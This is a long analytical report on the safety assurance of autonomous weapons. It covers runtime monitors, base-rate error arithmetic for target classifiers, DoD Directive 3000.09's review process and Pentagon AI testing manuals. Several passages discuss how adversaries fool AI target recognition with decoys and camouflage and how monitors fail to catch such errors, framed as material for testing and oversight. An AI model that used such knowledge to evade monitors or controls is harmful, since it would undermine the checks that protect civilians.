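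The same problem affects the software. Suppose each of ten drones has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a certain kind of decoy for a tank. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten making the mistake would be 1 in 10²⁰. But they run identical software, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. Once a decoy has worked, the enemy can keep using it, so the 3/n bound from earlier tests no longer applies.

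### Stopping is not always safe

A ground robot that halts on a narrow road may trap the trucks behind it under fire. A drone that lands may give the enemy a weapon and its software. The US Navy's experimental missile monitor issued a destruct command when testers simulated a loss of GPS. That response is sensible on a test range, but in a war it would let anyone with a strong enough jammer destroy the missile.

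Designers may therefore let a weapon continue after it loses contact. The only human instructions left are then those given before launch, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. He describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without a radio link. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. A collision monitor like those on civil aircraft might have steered the drone over the building, but the drone would then have continued towards the propane tanks.

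Unlike a shuttle, a weapon can hold its fire as a fallback. A drone hunting trucks usually only misses an opportunity by doing this, but if a gun defending a ship against missiles holds its fire, the ship may be lost. A weapon's safety case therefore needs a fallback chosen for each task, and sometimes every option endangers somebody.

### Counting harm as failure

Waymo can judge its cars by counting injuries, because every injury is unwanted. A count of the people a weapon has killed doesn't show how often it failed unless somebody establishes who they were.

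Identifying what failed can be difficult even after a thorough investigation by journalists. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had performed its narrow task of finding a vehicle. The mistake was about who was inside, and a human commander decided to attack.

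The military may not know which of its strikes used AI. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, investigated a strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally, but a spokesperson said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate. It is also hard to tell whether Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths that Shabibi reports, or whether commanders were attacking more often. His narrower finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is easier to support.

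### What nobody can write as a formula

For an armed drone, engineers could write four limits that a monitor can calculate:

- The height must be above a minimum.
- The position must be inside a boundary on the map.
- The time since launch must be below a maximum.
- The classifier must label the target as a permitted class, such as "tank", with enough confidence.

The monitor could block the weapon whenever the drone broke one of these limits. But the target class is a weaker limit than the others. Engineers can verify an altimeter by conventional methods, whereas the target label comes from a learned network, the kind of component the monitor is supposed to guard against. The monitor can therefore only restrict attacks to objects that the network labels as tanks, which may not be tanks.

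Even a correct label wouldn't establish whether an attack was lawful. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. An object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so its status can change while it looks the same. A school bus, normally protected, may become a lawful target if soldiers are using it to move ammunition, and attacking a tank may be unlawful if its crew has climbed out to surrender.

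People are even harder to classify. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. No sensor measures intent, and a soldier has to infer from context what the child is doing.

Proportionality is a separate rule. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage that the attacker expects. An engineer could try to write it as:

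C ≤ kA

Here C is the expected civilian harm, A is the expected military advantage, and k is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Each term causes a different problem.

C is at least something investigators can sometimes check afterwards, but it is easy to underestimate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile-phone data. It reportedly made no allowance for phones that were off or for children without phones. If a building sheltered 30 people, including 12 children without phones and six adults whose phones were dead, this method would count only 12.

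A depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal on the morning of an offensive and almost nothing a week later, although the bridge would look the same in a drone's camera images. The law gives no number for k, and reasonable commanders may disagree about it. A programmer who typed in a value would be making a legal and moral decision, and the monitor would enforce that value whether or not it was right.

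RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that if armed forces automate proportionality assessments, the senior people who own the risk must understand how accurate those assessments are. This is reasonable for the estimate of civilian harm, but accuracy has no clear meaning for the whole proportionality judgement, because testers have no agreed set of correct answers to compare it with.

Legal review before a weapon enters service doesn't close the gap either. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that recommend targets, could in principle pass a formal review. The greater difficulty is how people use them, because the systems produce so many targets so quickly. A reviewer who examines only the software may miss that problem.

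### A thousand vehicles, ten targets

A small error rate can make a large share of attacks mistaken when lawful targets are rare. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 vehicles pass along a road, and only ten are lawful targets. Its classifier recognises 99 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. It therefore flags about ten targets (99 percent of 10) and about ten civilian vehicles (1 percent of 990).

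If the drone attacks everything the classifier flags, half of its attacks are mistaken, and some may be unlawful, even though the classifier classifies 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly. The drone's flight-safety monitors would not intervene, because the drone would still be within their limits.

The general formula for the share of attacks that hit a lawful target is:

share = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

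p is the proportion of vehicles that are lawful targets, s is the proportion of those that the classifier recognises, and f is the proportion of other vehicles that it wrongly flags as targets. The table shows how the result changes.

| Situation, per 1,000 vehicles | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets, original classifier | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
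| 100 targets | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 target | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 targets, with camouflage that cuts recognition to 60% | 6 | 9.9 | 62% |
| 10 targets, and only 1 in 10,000 other vehicles flagged | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

Camouflage reduces the number of correct attacks, so a larger share of attacks are mistaken even though the classifier flags no more civilian vehicles than before. If commanders respond by sending more drones to destroy the same number of targets, more civilians will die. An enemy who moves away from the road has the same effect as camouflage, because the civilian traffic stays.

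Bringing mistaken attacks down to 1 percent would require the classifier to wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles. To show this by the 3/n bound, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm, and those vehicles would have to resemble the traffic where the army plans to fight. The Ukrainian test set that Alblas and colleagues used contained 289 pictures.

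*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports 98 percent accuracy at identifying detailed features of targets in a public set of radar images. The test was favourable because the images came from a fixed collection and nobody was changing the vehicles to fool the model. If a classifier on the imaginary road correctly classified 98 percent of targets and 98 percent of other vehicles, two thirds of its attacks would still be mistaken.

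An army could have a second classifier or a person confirm each target. As with the shuttle's two sensors, this helps much less if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first. Both classifiers might mistake a farm vehicle with a long boom for a rocket launcher, and a person with a few seconds to decide may accept the first classifier's answer.

### The case against commercial models

Armed forces have begun to use commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, in choosing targets. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear, defence and aviation systems and at OpenAI, argues more broadly, with her colleagues at the AI Now Institute, that these models can't currently meet the standard of assurance that defence systems require.

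Khlaaf and Myers West say that society should decide beforehand, through public debate, what level of risk a safety case has to meet for each use, and that engineers should then supply the evidence. These targets can be exact. On the established scale of safety integrity levels, a safety function at the lowest level may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times that it is needed, while one at the highest level may fail no more than once in 10,000. If each civilian vehicle on the imaginary road counts as one occasion when the function is needed, the required false-alarm rate is on the border of the highest level.

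AI companies usually publish scores on general tests. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no general test for vehicles. A high score on puzzles is therefore poor evidence that a model can choose targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that company tests in controlled settings reveal little about how people use a model under time pressure in a military hierarchy.

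They also argue that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data, while war constantly produces new situations. Such an absolute claim about neural networks is hard to defend in 2026, when general models solve many problems that weren't in their training data. The model that Alblas and colleagues tested did well on two of the three Ukrainian videos without added military training, though some of those public images may have been in its original training data. A weaker claim, that performance can fall sharply and unpredictably when conditions change, fits the results from the third video and the camouflage tests.

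Errors can also build up when several models work in sequence. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a joint project of Airwars and AI Now, illustrates this with a fictional attack in which one program translates an intercepted message, another gives its sender a risk score, and a third identifies boxes and people in drone video. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. If an attack depended on five such steps, each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, all five would be right only 77 percent of the time. A careful analyst could catch some errors, but people under time pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendation.

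In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes a real case in which a language model that the Israeli military used to translate intercepted Arabic confused a word for "payment" with "payload". The error put people on a target list, but somebody caught it. She also puts the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60 percent, but gives no source. Measured results range from 45 percent on one Ukrainian video to 98 percent on the radar images, so her figure shouldn't be applied to military AI in general.

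Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that training data is in effect a model's specification. A military buyer who can't inspect a commercial model's training data can't check what the developer specified. Alblas and colleagues, who work in defence research, make a similar point about models from outside suppliers. Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that attackers can recover training data or copy a model's behaviour by querying it, and conclude that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

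This is a strong argument that the evidence for such uses is missing, but weaker proof that nobody could ever supply it, because Khlaaf and her colleagues rely on standards, reported cases and other people's tests and don't try to build a safety case for a particular model. The argument also applies less to small, purpose-built models with documented training data, which they say can be more effective at a given military task.

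### Human error and narrower tasks

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers also make terrible mistakes. Ramos describes one he made during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, his men hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. His sources had all agreed but were misleading, so human errors aren't always independent either.

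If soldiers watching the imaginary road recognised 90 percent of targets and wrongly flagged 2 percent of other vehicles, 69 percent of their attacks would be mistaken, compared with 50 percent of the classifier's. Refusing to use the classifier could then lead to more civilian deaths.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to treat equal error rates as equal safety, since a flaw in shared software can appear everywhere at once, while one soldier's misjudgement affects one place. But it doesn't settle what a commander should do if a machine does make fewer mistakes than the soldiers available. Finding out whether it does would require testing both on the same task under the same conditions, including an opponent who tries to deceive them. Ramos thinks AI might have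 helped him by pointing out contradictions in his information, but he wants a person to make the decision.

The more practical reply is to give weapons narrower tasks. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. Ships, radars and incoming missiles also have features that sensors can measure, such as size, radio signals and speed. Suppose 1,000 fast, low objects approach a warship during a war, and 900 are missiles. With the same 99 percent classifier, the ship would correctly fire at 891 missiles and mistakenly fire at one other object.

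The chance that an object classified as a missile really is one depends on the proportion of real missiles among the objects detected as much as on the classifier. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The task was narrow and the sensors were good, but there were many allied aircraft in the sky and very few missiles of that kind.

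The limits a monitor can enforce are also more useful when the task is narrow. A navy could restrict an anti-ship weapon to one patch of sea for two hours and allow it to attack only large vessels with a certain military radar. The safety case would then need evidence that no civilian ship in the area fits that description, or that the area contains no civilian ships. People would have to supply this evidence, and it would soon go out of date. A fishing boat travelling at 15 knots covers about 56 kilometres in two hours, so a patrol that found the area empty would also have to search at least that far beyond the boundary to rule out such a boat entering during those two hours.

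## What does Directive 3000.09 require before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

If the US Navy wanted to field an anti-ship weapon of this kind, DoD Directive 3000.09 would require it to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. Because the weapon selects its own targets, three senior officials would also have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The Directive's purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The president ordered a revision in June 2026. It was due in early September but doesn't appear to be public yet, so the January 2023 version is still the published rule.

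The Directive covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed machines. It probably doesn't cover an unarmed drone that finds targets for artillery, although the drone's mistakes could kill people.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls the term flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

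The human judgment that the Directive requires can come entirely before launch. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where radio links don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can override it afterwards. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) counts both decisions as human judgment, although there is no human in the loop in the usual sense of a person approving each target.

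The Directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, including some who have worked under it. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who helped set requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy had no such rule and expressly exempted from senior review some of the uses he thought it forbade. The belief has survived the 2023 rewrite. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may describe how American forces behave.

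The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. On the day the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Officials can reject a weapon, but the directive does not require them to reject any particular type, even one that selects people as targets.

The flexible wording lets one standard cover both a missile and a ship's gun, but it gives reviewers no clear threshold. One commander might authorise a drone to attack tanks in a single valley for an hour, and another might authorise the same across a whole country for a month. Both are human decisions, and the Directive doesn't define when such a decision becomes too remote from the attack.

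### What the testing clauses require

Directive 3000.09 requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, stays within the limits set by its commander and is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. These requirements apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior review. Several of the requirements resemble civilian safety assurance methods.

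| What the Directive requires | Nearest civilian method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon completes its attack within limits of time, place and other conditions, or else stops or asks an operator. | Operational design domain and runtime assurance | The Directive doesn't require an independent monitor or a verified backup. |
| Testers check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions. | Verification and validation | The conditions include an enemy who adapts. |
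| After a software change, testers use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. | Scenario simulation | No clause says how to show that the simulator is accurate. |
| The armed service watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. | In-service measurements under UL 4600 | The service also has to look for interference by hostile parties. |
| Senior officials verify a list of criteria. | Assurance case | The Directive doesn't require a structured argument or an assessor from outside the Pentagon. |

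This resemblance doesn't show that the Pentagon borrowed from civilian standards. The directive's 2012 version already required a weapon that couldn't finish its attack in time to stop or ask an operator. ASTM published F3269 in 2017, and UL 4600 came out in 2020.

Testers must assume "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They have to decide which countermeasures an enemy could manage, but they don't have to try every conceivable one. Hiding a tank under nets and branches would surely qualify if the weapon recognises tanks by camera.

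The Directive sets no acceptable failure rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't specify those thresholds. Suppose officials would accept one unintended engagement in 100 attacks. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 300 test attacks with no unintended engagements. If each test used up a $35,000 LUCAS drone, the drones alone would cost about $10.5 million. The Directive would also permit officials to accept one in ten, which would require about 30 tests and $1 million in drones.

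### Retesting after a software change

After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features. They must also look for new "operating states" and for changes to the "state transition matrix", a table of how the weapon can move from one state to another.

For example, a drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Its original software lets it attack only from the tracking state. An update adds no new states but accidentally lets the drone go straight from returning to attacking, so a drone that an operator has called back could still strike something. The Directive says such a change may require operational testing of the whole system, if the Pentagon's director of operational testing orders it.

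This method suits conventional software better than neural networks. Retraining the drone's classifier might make it mistake farm vehicles for tanks without adding a state or a connection. Testers would have to find the problem by trying the new version on pictures or real vehicles, under the general duty to check changes.

CSIS asked in 2022 whether a weapon would have to go back to senior officials for review each time it was retrained, which could make frequent updates impossible. The 2023 Directive requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that the existing approval doesn't cover the new version. The Directive doesn't define "substantially". CSIS had suggested that officials approve the retraining process itself and list in advance which new features would need another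 review. Officials could still do this when they write an approval, but the Directive doesn't require it.

### Who signs, and what they check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American military officer, sign off before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs off before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment does so before fielding.

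Formal development begins only after early design work, and Horowitz stresses that the Directive doesn't limit research, prototypes or experiments before then. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon bought it, so a prototype used in war counts as fielded.

There are seven criteria at each stage. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
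|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it. | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it, and that people can use the weapon lawfully. |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon's design keeps attacks within time, place and other limits, or makes it stop or ask. | No separate criterion |
| Risk to people and things that aren't targets | The design and plan for use account for it. | No separate criterion |
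| Failures and interference | The design minimises them. | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for noticing changes that could cause failures. |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests. | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. |
| Operators | No separate criterion | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls. |
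| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles. | Its use will follow them. |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a full review. |

Before fielding, officials must verify that the tests "assess" the weapon's performance, including against enemy action, but the testing clause sets no minimum score. The three signatories decide whether the results are good enough.

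A working group supports them, with members from the offices of the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the AI office, the director of operational testing and the Joint Staff. The group also tells programme managers whether their weapon needs the review and helps them prepare for it. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so they can see secret evidence but are not independent of the government.

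Experts disagree about how demanding the process is. Horowitz calls it "a simple checklist" of rules that every weapon should meet anyway. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis, called the 2012 version "incredibly rigorous". The criteria are mostly familiar, as Horowitz says, but a programme manager has to collect evidence for all of them and persuade three very senior officials to sign. How hard that is depends on what evidence those officials accept, which outsiders can't see.

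### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons don't need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel (equipment rather than people).
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody on board, again by attacking only materiel.
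- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming a radar.

The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980, is in the second group. An operator can switch it to automatic when missiles arrive faster than a person can deal with them. Horowitz cites its recent use in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles as evidence that autonomous weapons can be safe.

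The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader in one respect, because it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. A gun on a robot boat might qualify if it fired at a slow drone that was merely following the boat. The gun would still need an operator who could intervene, and it would have to pass the ordinary tests and legal review.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the approvals and their criteria, but not the separate testing section or the armed services' duty to arrange a legal review. A weapon with a waiver therefore still formally needs testing and a legal review, but the officials who would have checked the results no longer have to.

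### One munition, two routes through the flowchart

The 2023 text includes a flowchart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. They might apply it to a hypothetical loitering munition, a small drone that circles for up to an hour, then dives into a target and explodes.

In the basic version, an operator watches the drone's video and chooses a particular tank, which the munition then chases even if the radio link fails. The first step in the flowchart is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether its only intended use is semi-autonomous. The munition meets this test, so it goes straight to the ordinary process for developing and buying weapons. Officials should record why it is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

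The engineers then write an update. An operator can now mark an area ten kilometres square, and the munition attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds there. A model of tank is not a "specific target group", so the munition is now selecting its own targets. No earlier approval covers it, and the answer to the opening question becomes no. The flowchart continues:

1. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel, and does it defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks? No, it goes out to hunt tanks and doesn't defend anything.
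2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel, and does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels? No, for the same reason.
3. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? No, it explodes.

The update therefore needs senior review, although the airframe, camera and warhead are the same. Before formal development, the engineers would have to show how the munition stays inside the square and what it does when the hour is nearly over. They would also need a plan for testing it against decoys and camouflage, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they would need a second approval, based on test results, trained operators and a completed legal review. If the officials refuse at either stage, the flowchart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

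A weapon with both the original mode and the new one would still need review and approval. The programme manager could avoid the review by removing the new mode. If a commander later wanted to restore that mode, the senior officials would have to approve it.

A harder case lies between the two versions. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical operator who sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The mission begins as semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 40 km/h, each could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where it was seen, a circle of roughly 560 square kilometres that may also contain other tanks of the same model. The Directive doesn't say whether the drones may search for the original tanks one by one. If they can't tell those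 tanks from the others, they are in practice searching for any tank of that model, which would make the weapon autonomous.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2017 changes to Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense describes as administrative, only updated titles and references. The 2023 rewrite made several substantive changes.

| Subject | 2012 and 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
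| Military signatory | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice chairman |
| Criteria | Five before formal development, six before fielding | Seven at each stage |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting bases and vehicles with people in them | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, place and other conditions |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets. | No separate rule |
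| AI | No specific criteria | The Pentagon's AI principles apply at both stages. |
| Urgent waiver | It can't remove the legal review from the senior process. | No such exception |

Dropping the rule about lost radio links probably changed less than it seems to, because under the 2023 text a munition designed to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. The old rule was clearer for engineers, though, because it stated directly what the weapon must not do.

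The Pentagon also softened its language about testing. In 2012 it said tests would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas in 2023 it said they would provide "sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is more accurate, since no number of successful trials can rule out a failure. But the 2023 text gives the director of operational testing more discretion over which follow-up tests a changed weapon needs.

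Supporters and critics agree that the rewrite wasn't radical. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, but thought the Directive didn't adequately address the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons.

### What is known about completed reviews

No weapon seems to have gone through senior review in the directive's first decade. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, DefenseScoop reported. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

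Nobody had tried to pass the review, which Allen took as perhaps the strongest proof of its rigour. That inference is doubtful, because his own article shows that some officers wrongly thought the policy required a human in the loop, and they may have stayed away for that reason. Other programmes didn't need to apply because their weapons were semi-autonomous or defensive.

A senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the process had started but that the details were classified. The Pentagon has since declined to discuss particular weapons. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it hadn't.

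Congress has given itself more access than the public has:

- Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees about any change to the Directive within 30 days and explain it.
- Under the following year's act, it must report annually on approvals, waivers and weapons still under review, with the dates of approvals and waivers. DefenseScoop (2024) gave the deadline for the first report as 31 December 2025, and the Congressional Research Service says the duty lasts until the end of 2029.
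- The act for 2026 requires notice of each waiver within 30 days. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* reproduces the text, under which the notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. The same act adds legal reviews to the annual report.

The Pentagon may put details of the reports and waivers in a classified annex. Committee members may therefore know which weapons the officials have approved, but outsiders still can't tell whether the review has ever stopped one.

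Some public evidence is available about one of the criteria, compliance with the Pentagon's AI principles. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which found that military AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The watchdog examined projects including target recognition and a way to see through camouflage. A project in early research doesn't yet need senior approval, so this finding doesn't show that officials approved a weapon that failed the criterion. But an autonomous weapon built on such a project would have to meet the criterion before formal development, unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

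## How do military testers apply these methods?

Officials who approve an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 depend on evidence from others, mostly produced in a long sequence of tests. The tests overlap in practice, and a serious fault can send a weapon back to an earlier one.

| Step | Main question | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor testing | Does the product do what the contract specifies? | The manufacturer |
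| Developmental testing | What can the design do, and where does it fail? | The programme manager and government test teams |
| Safety and airworthiness approval | Are the remaining hazards acceptable? | The programme manager applies, and the armed service's safety or airworthiness authority decides. |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary troops carry out the mission with it in realistic conditions? | The armed service's operational test agency |
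| Testing after fielding | Has the system or its surroundings changed? | The programme manager and the operational testers |

Operational testers work outside the programme they test because a manager who is late and over budget has a reason to want good results. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees their work on major programmes and approves their plans. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the defense secretary's senior adviser on operational and live-fire testing. Live-fire tests examine how much damage a weapon does and how well a vehicle survives an attack. The Pentagon cut the director's staff sharply in 2025.

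A weapon may need safety approval several times, because people have to be safe around it during tests as well as in service. The US Army, for example, makes a "materiel release" decision before soldiers use equipment in tests, training or operations. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, explains that an Army safety office was adapting this process for AI because the Army wanted to field new capabilities quickly with limited resources.

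### Written procedures since 2023

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that the Air Force was at an early stage in using AI and had no standard, repeatable way of testing it. The committee recommended that the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian to lead the work. The Pentagon has since published a manual and two guidebooks that apply to all the armed services. These documents supply much of the missing procedure, but they can't show whether testers have the staff and test ranges to follow it.

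Manuals set out what programmes must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The table lists two other sources that testers use.

| Document | Force | Mainly civilian in origin | Mainly military in origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing manual, December 2024 | Binding | Standard summaries of models and data, checks for drift | Tests of lethality and survival under attack |
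| AI guidebook, February 2025 | Advice | A risk framework from NIST, the US civilian standards agency | Measures of mission performance |
| Autonomous systems guidebook, September 2025 | Advice | AMLAS and a NASA tool for assurance cases | Simulated enemies, exercises with crewed forces |
| Test frameworks from the Pentagon's AI office | Advice | Separate tests of the model and its users | Tests in a realistic mission |
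| MIL-STD-882E, Change 1, September 2023 | Binding when a contract requires it | Little, though civil aviation grades hazards in a similar way | Acceptance of risk by rank |

Runtime monitors don't fit in either column because their development moved back and forth between civil and military aviation. These appear to be the latest public versions of the manual, the guidebooks and the safety standard. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for weapons buyers, lists no newer AI guidebook up to April 2026, but the log is incomplete.

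### What operational testers must do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) describes four data sets for developing and testing a model. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both groups measure the model in the same way. The testers then use a fourth set that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data.

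This secrecy stops a developer from building a model that does well only on the test. Making the fourth set independent is harder. It must not contain any example from the other sets, but two frames from the same film count as different examples even if they are almost identical. Testers could therefore follow this rule and still test a model on scenes nearly identical to those it was trained on. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, which could expose the problem.

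Testers also have to cover many combinations of conditions. Suppose a drone has to recognise eight types of vehicle at ten distances, in five kinds of light, in five kinds of weather and under six kinds of cover. There are 8 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 12,000 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual lists, can reduce the work by covering every pair of conditions instead. This needs at least 80 tests, one for each pairing of vehicle and distance, and each test can cover other pairs at the same time. But the tests may miss a failure that occurs only when three or more conditions combine, such as failing to recognise a tank under nets at dusk in rain.

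Other requirements concern enemies, users and changes in service:

- Live-fire testers must try to corrupt the model's data, fool the model and extract information from it.
- Operational testers must check whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time.
- Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.
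- After fielding, testers must support monitoring, which can include automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version.

The access rule partly addresses the objection by Khlaaf and colleagues that military buyers can't check commercial models without seeing the training data. The rule works only if the buyer writes access into the contract, and a supplier with many civilian customers may refuse to agree to this.

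The manual sets no pass mark and doesn't itself require a runtime monitor or an assurance case. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, until testing procedures for them mature. Heron Systems' program learned to dogfight by reinforcement, so the exclusion covers a method already important in air combat. The Directive's testing clauses still apply to a weapon built this way, but testers have less detailed instructions for it.

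### Testing the monitor as well as the model

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why learned software needs denser testing. Testers of an ordinary aircraft can concentrate on the limits of its performance, such as its top speed. A neural network may also fail well within its normal operating conditions, and no theory predicts where. Testers may therefore use automated searches, in which each result helps determine the next test.

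Runtime assurance can limit the damage from such failures, but it gives testers more to check. The guidebook lists six questions:

- Can the monitor tell, in real time, when the model is unreliable?
- Does the system switch to the backup and back again quickly and reliably?
- Does the backup perform the mission adequately when it takes over?
- Do the parts behave badly together in ways that tests of each part wouldn't reveal?
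- If the backup is a person, will tiredness, boredom or slow reactions prevent that person from taking over?
- Can the whole arrangement work with the power and cooling available?

In civil practice, ASTM's recovery function has to keep an aircraft within its limits, even if the aircraft never reaches its destination. Pentagon testers also want the backup to carry out the mission. For a drone searching for trucks, the backup might be a simpler recognition program rather than a command to fly home. That would make the mission more likely to succeed, but the drone could also attack the wrong truck.

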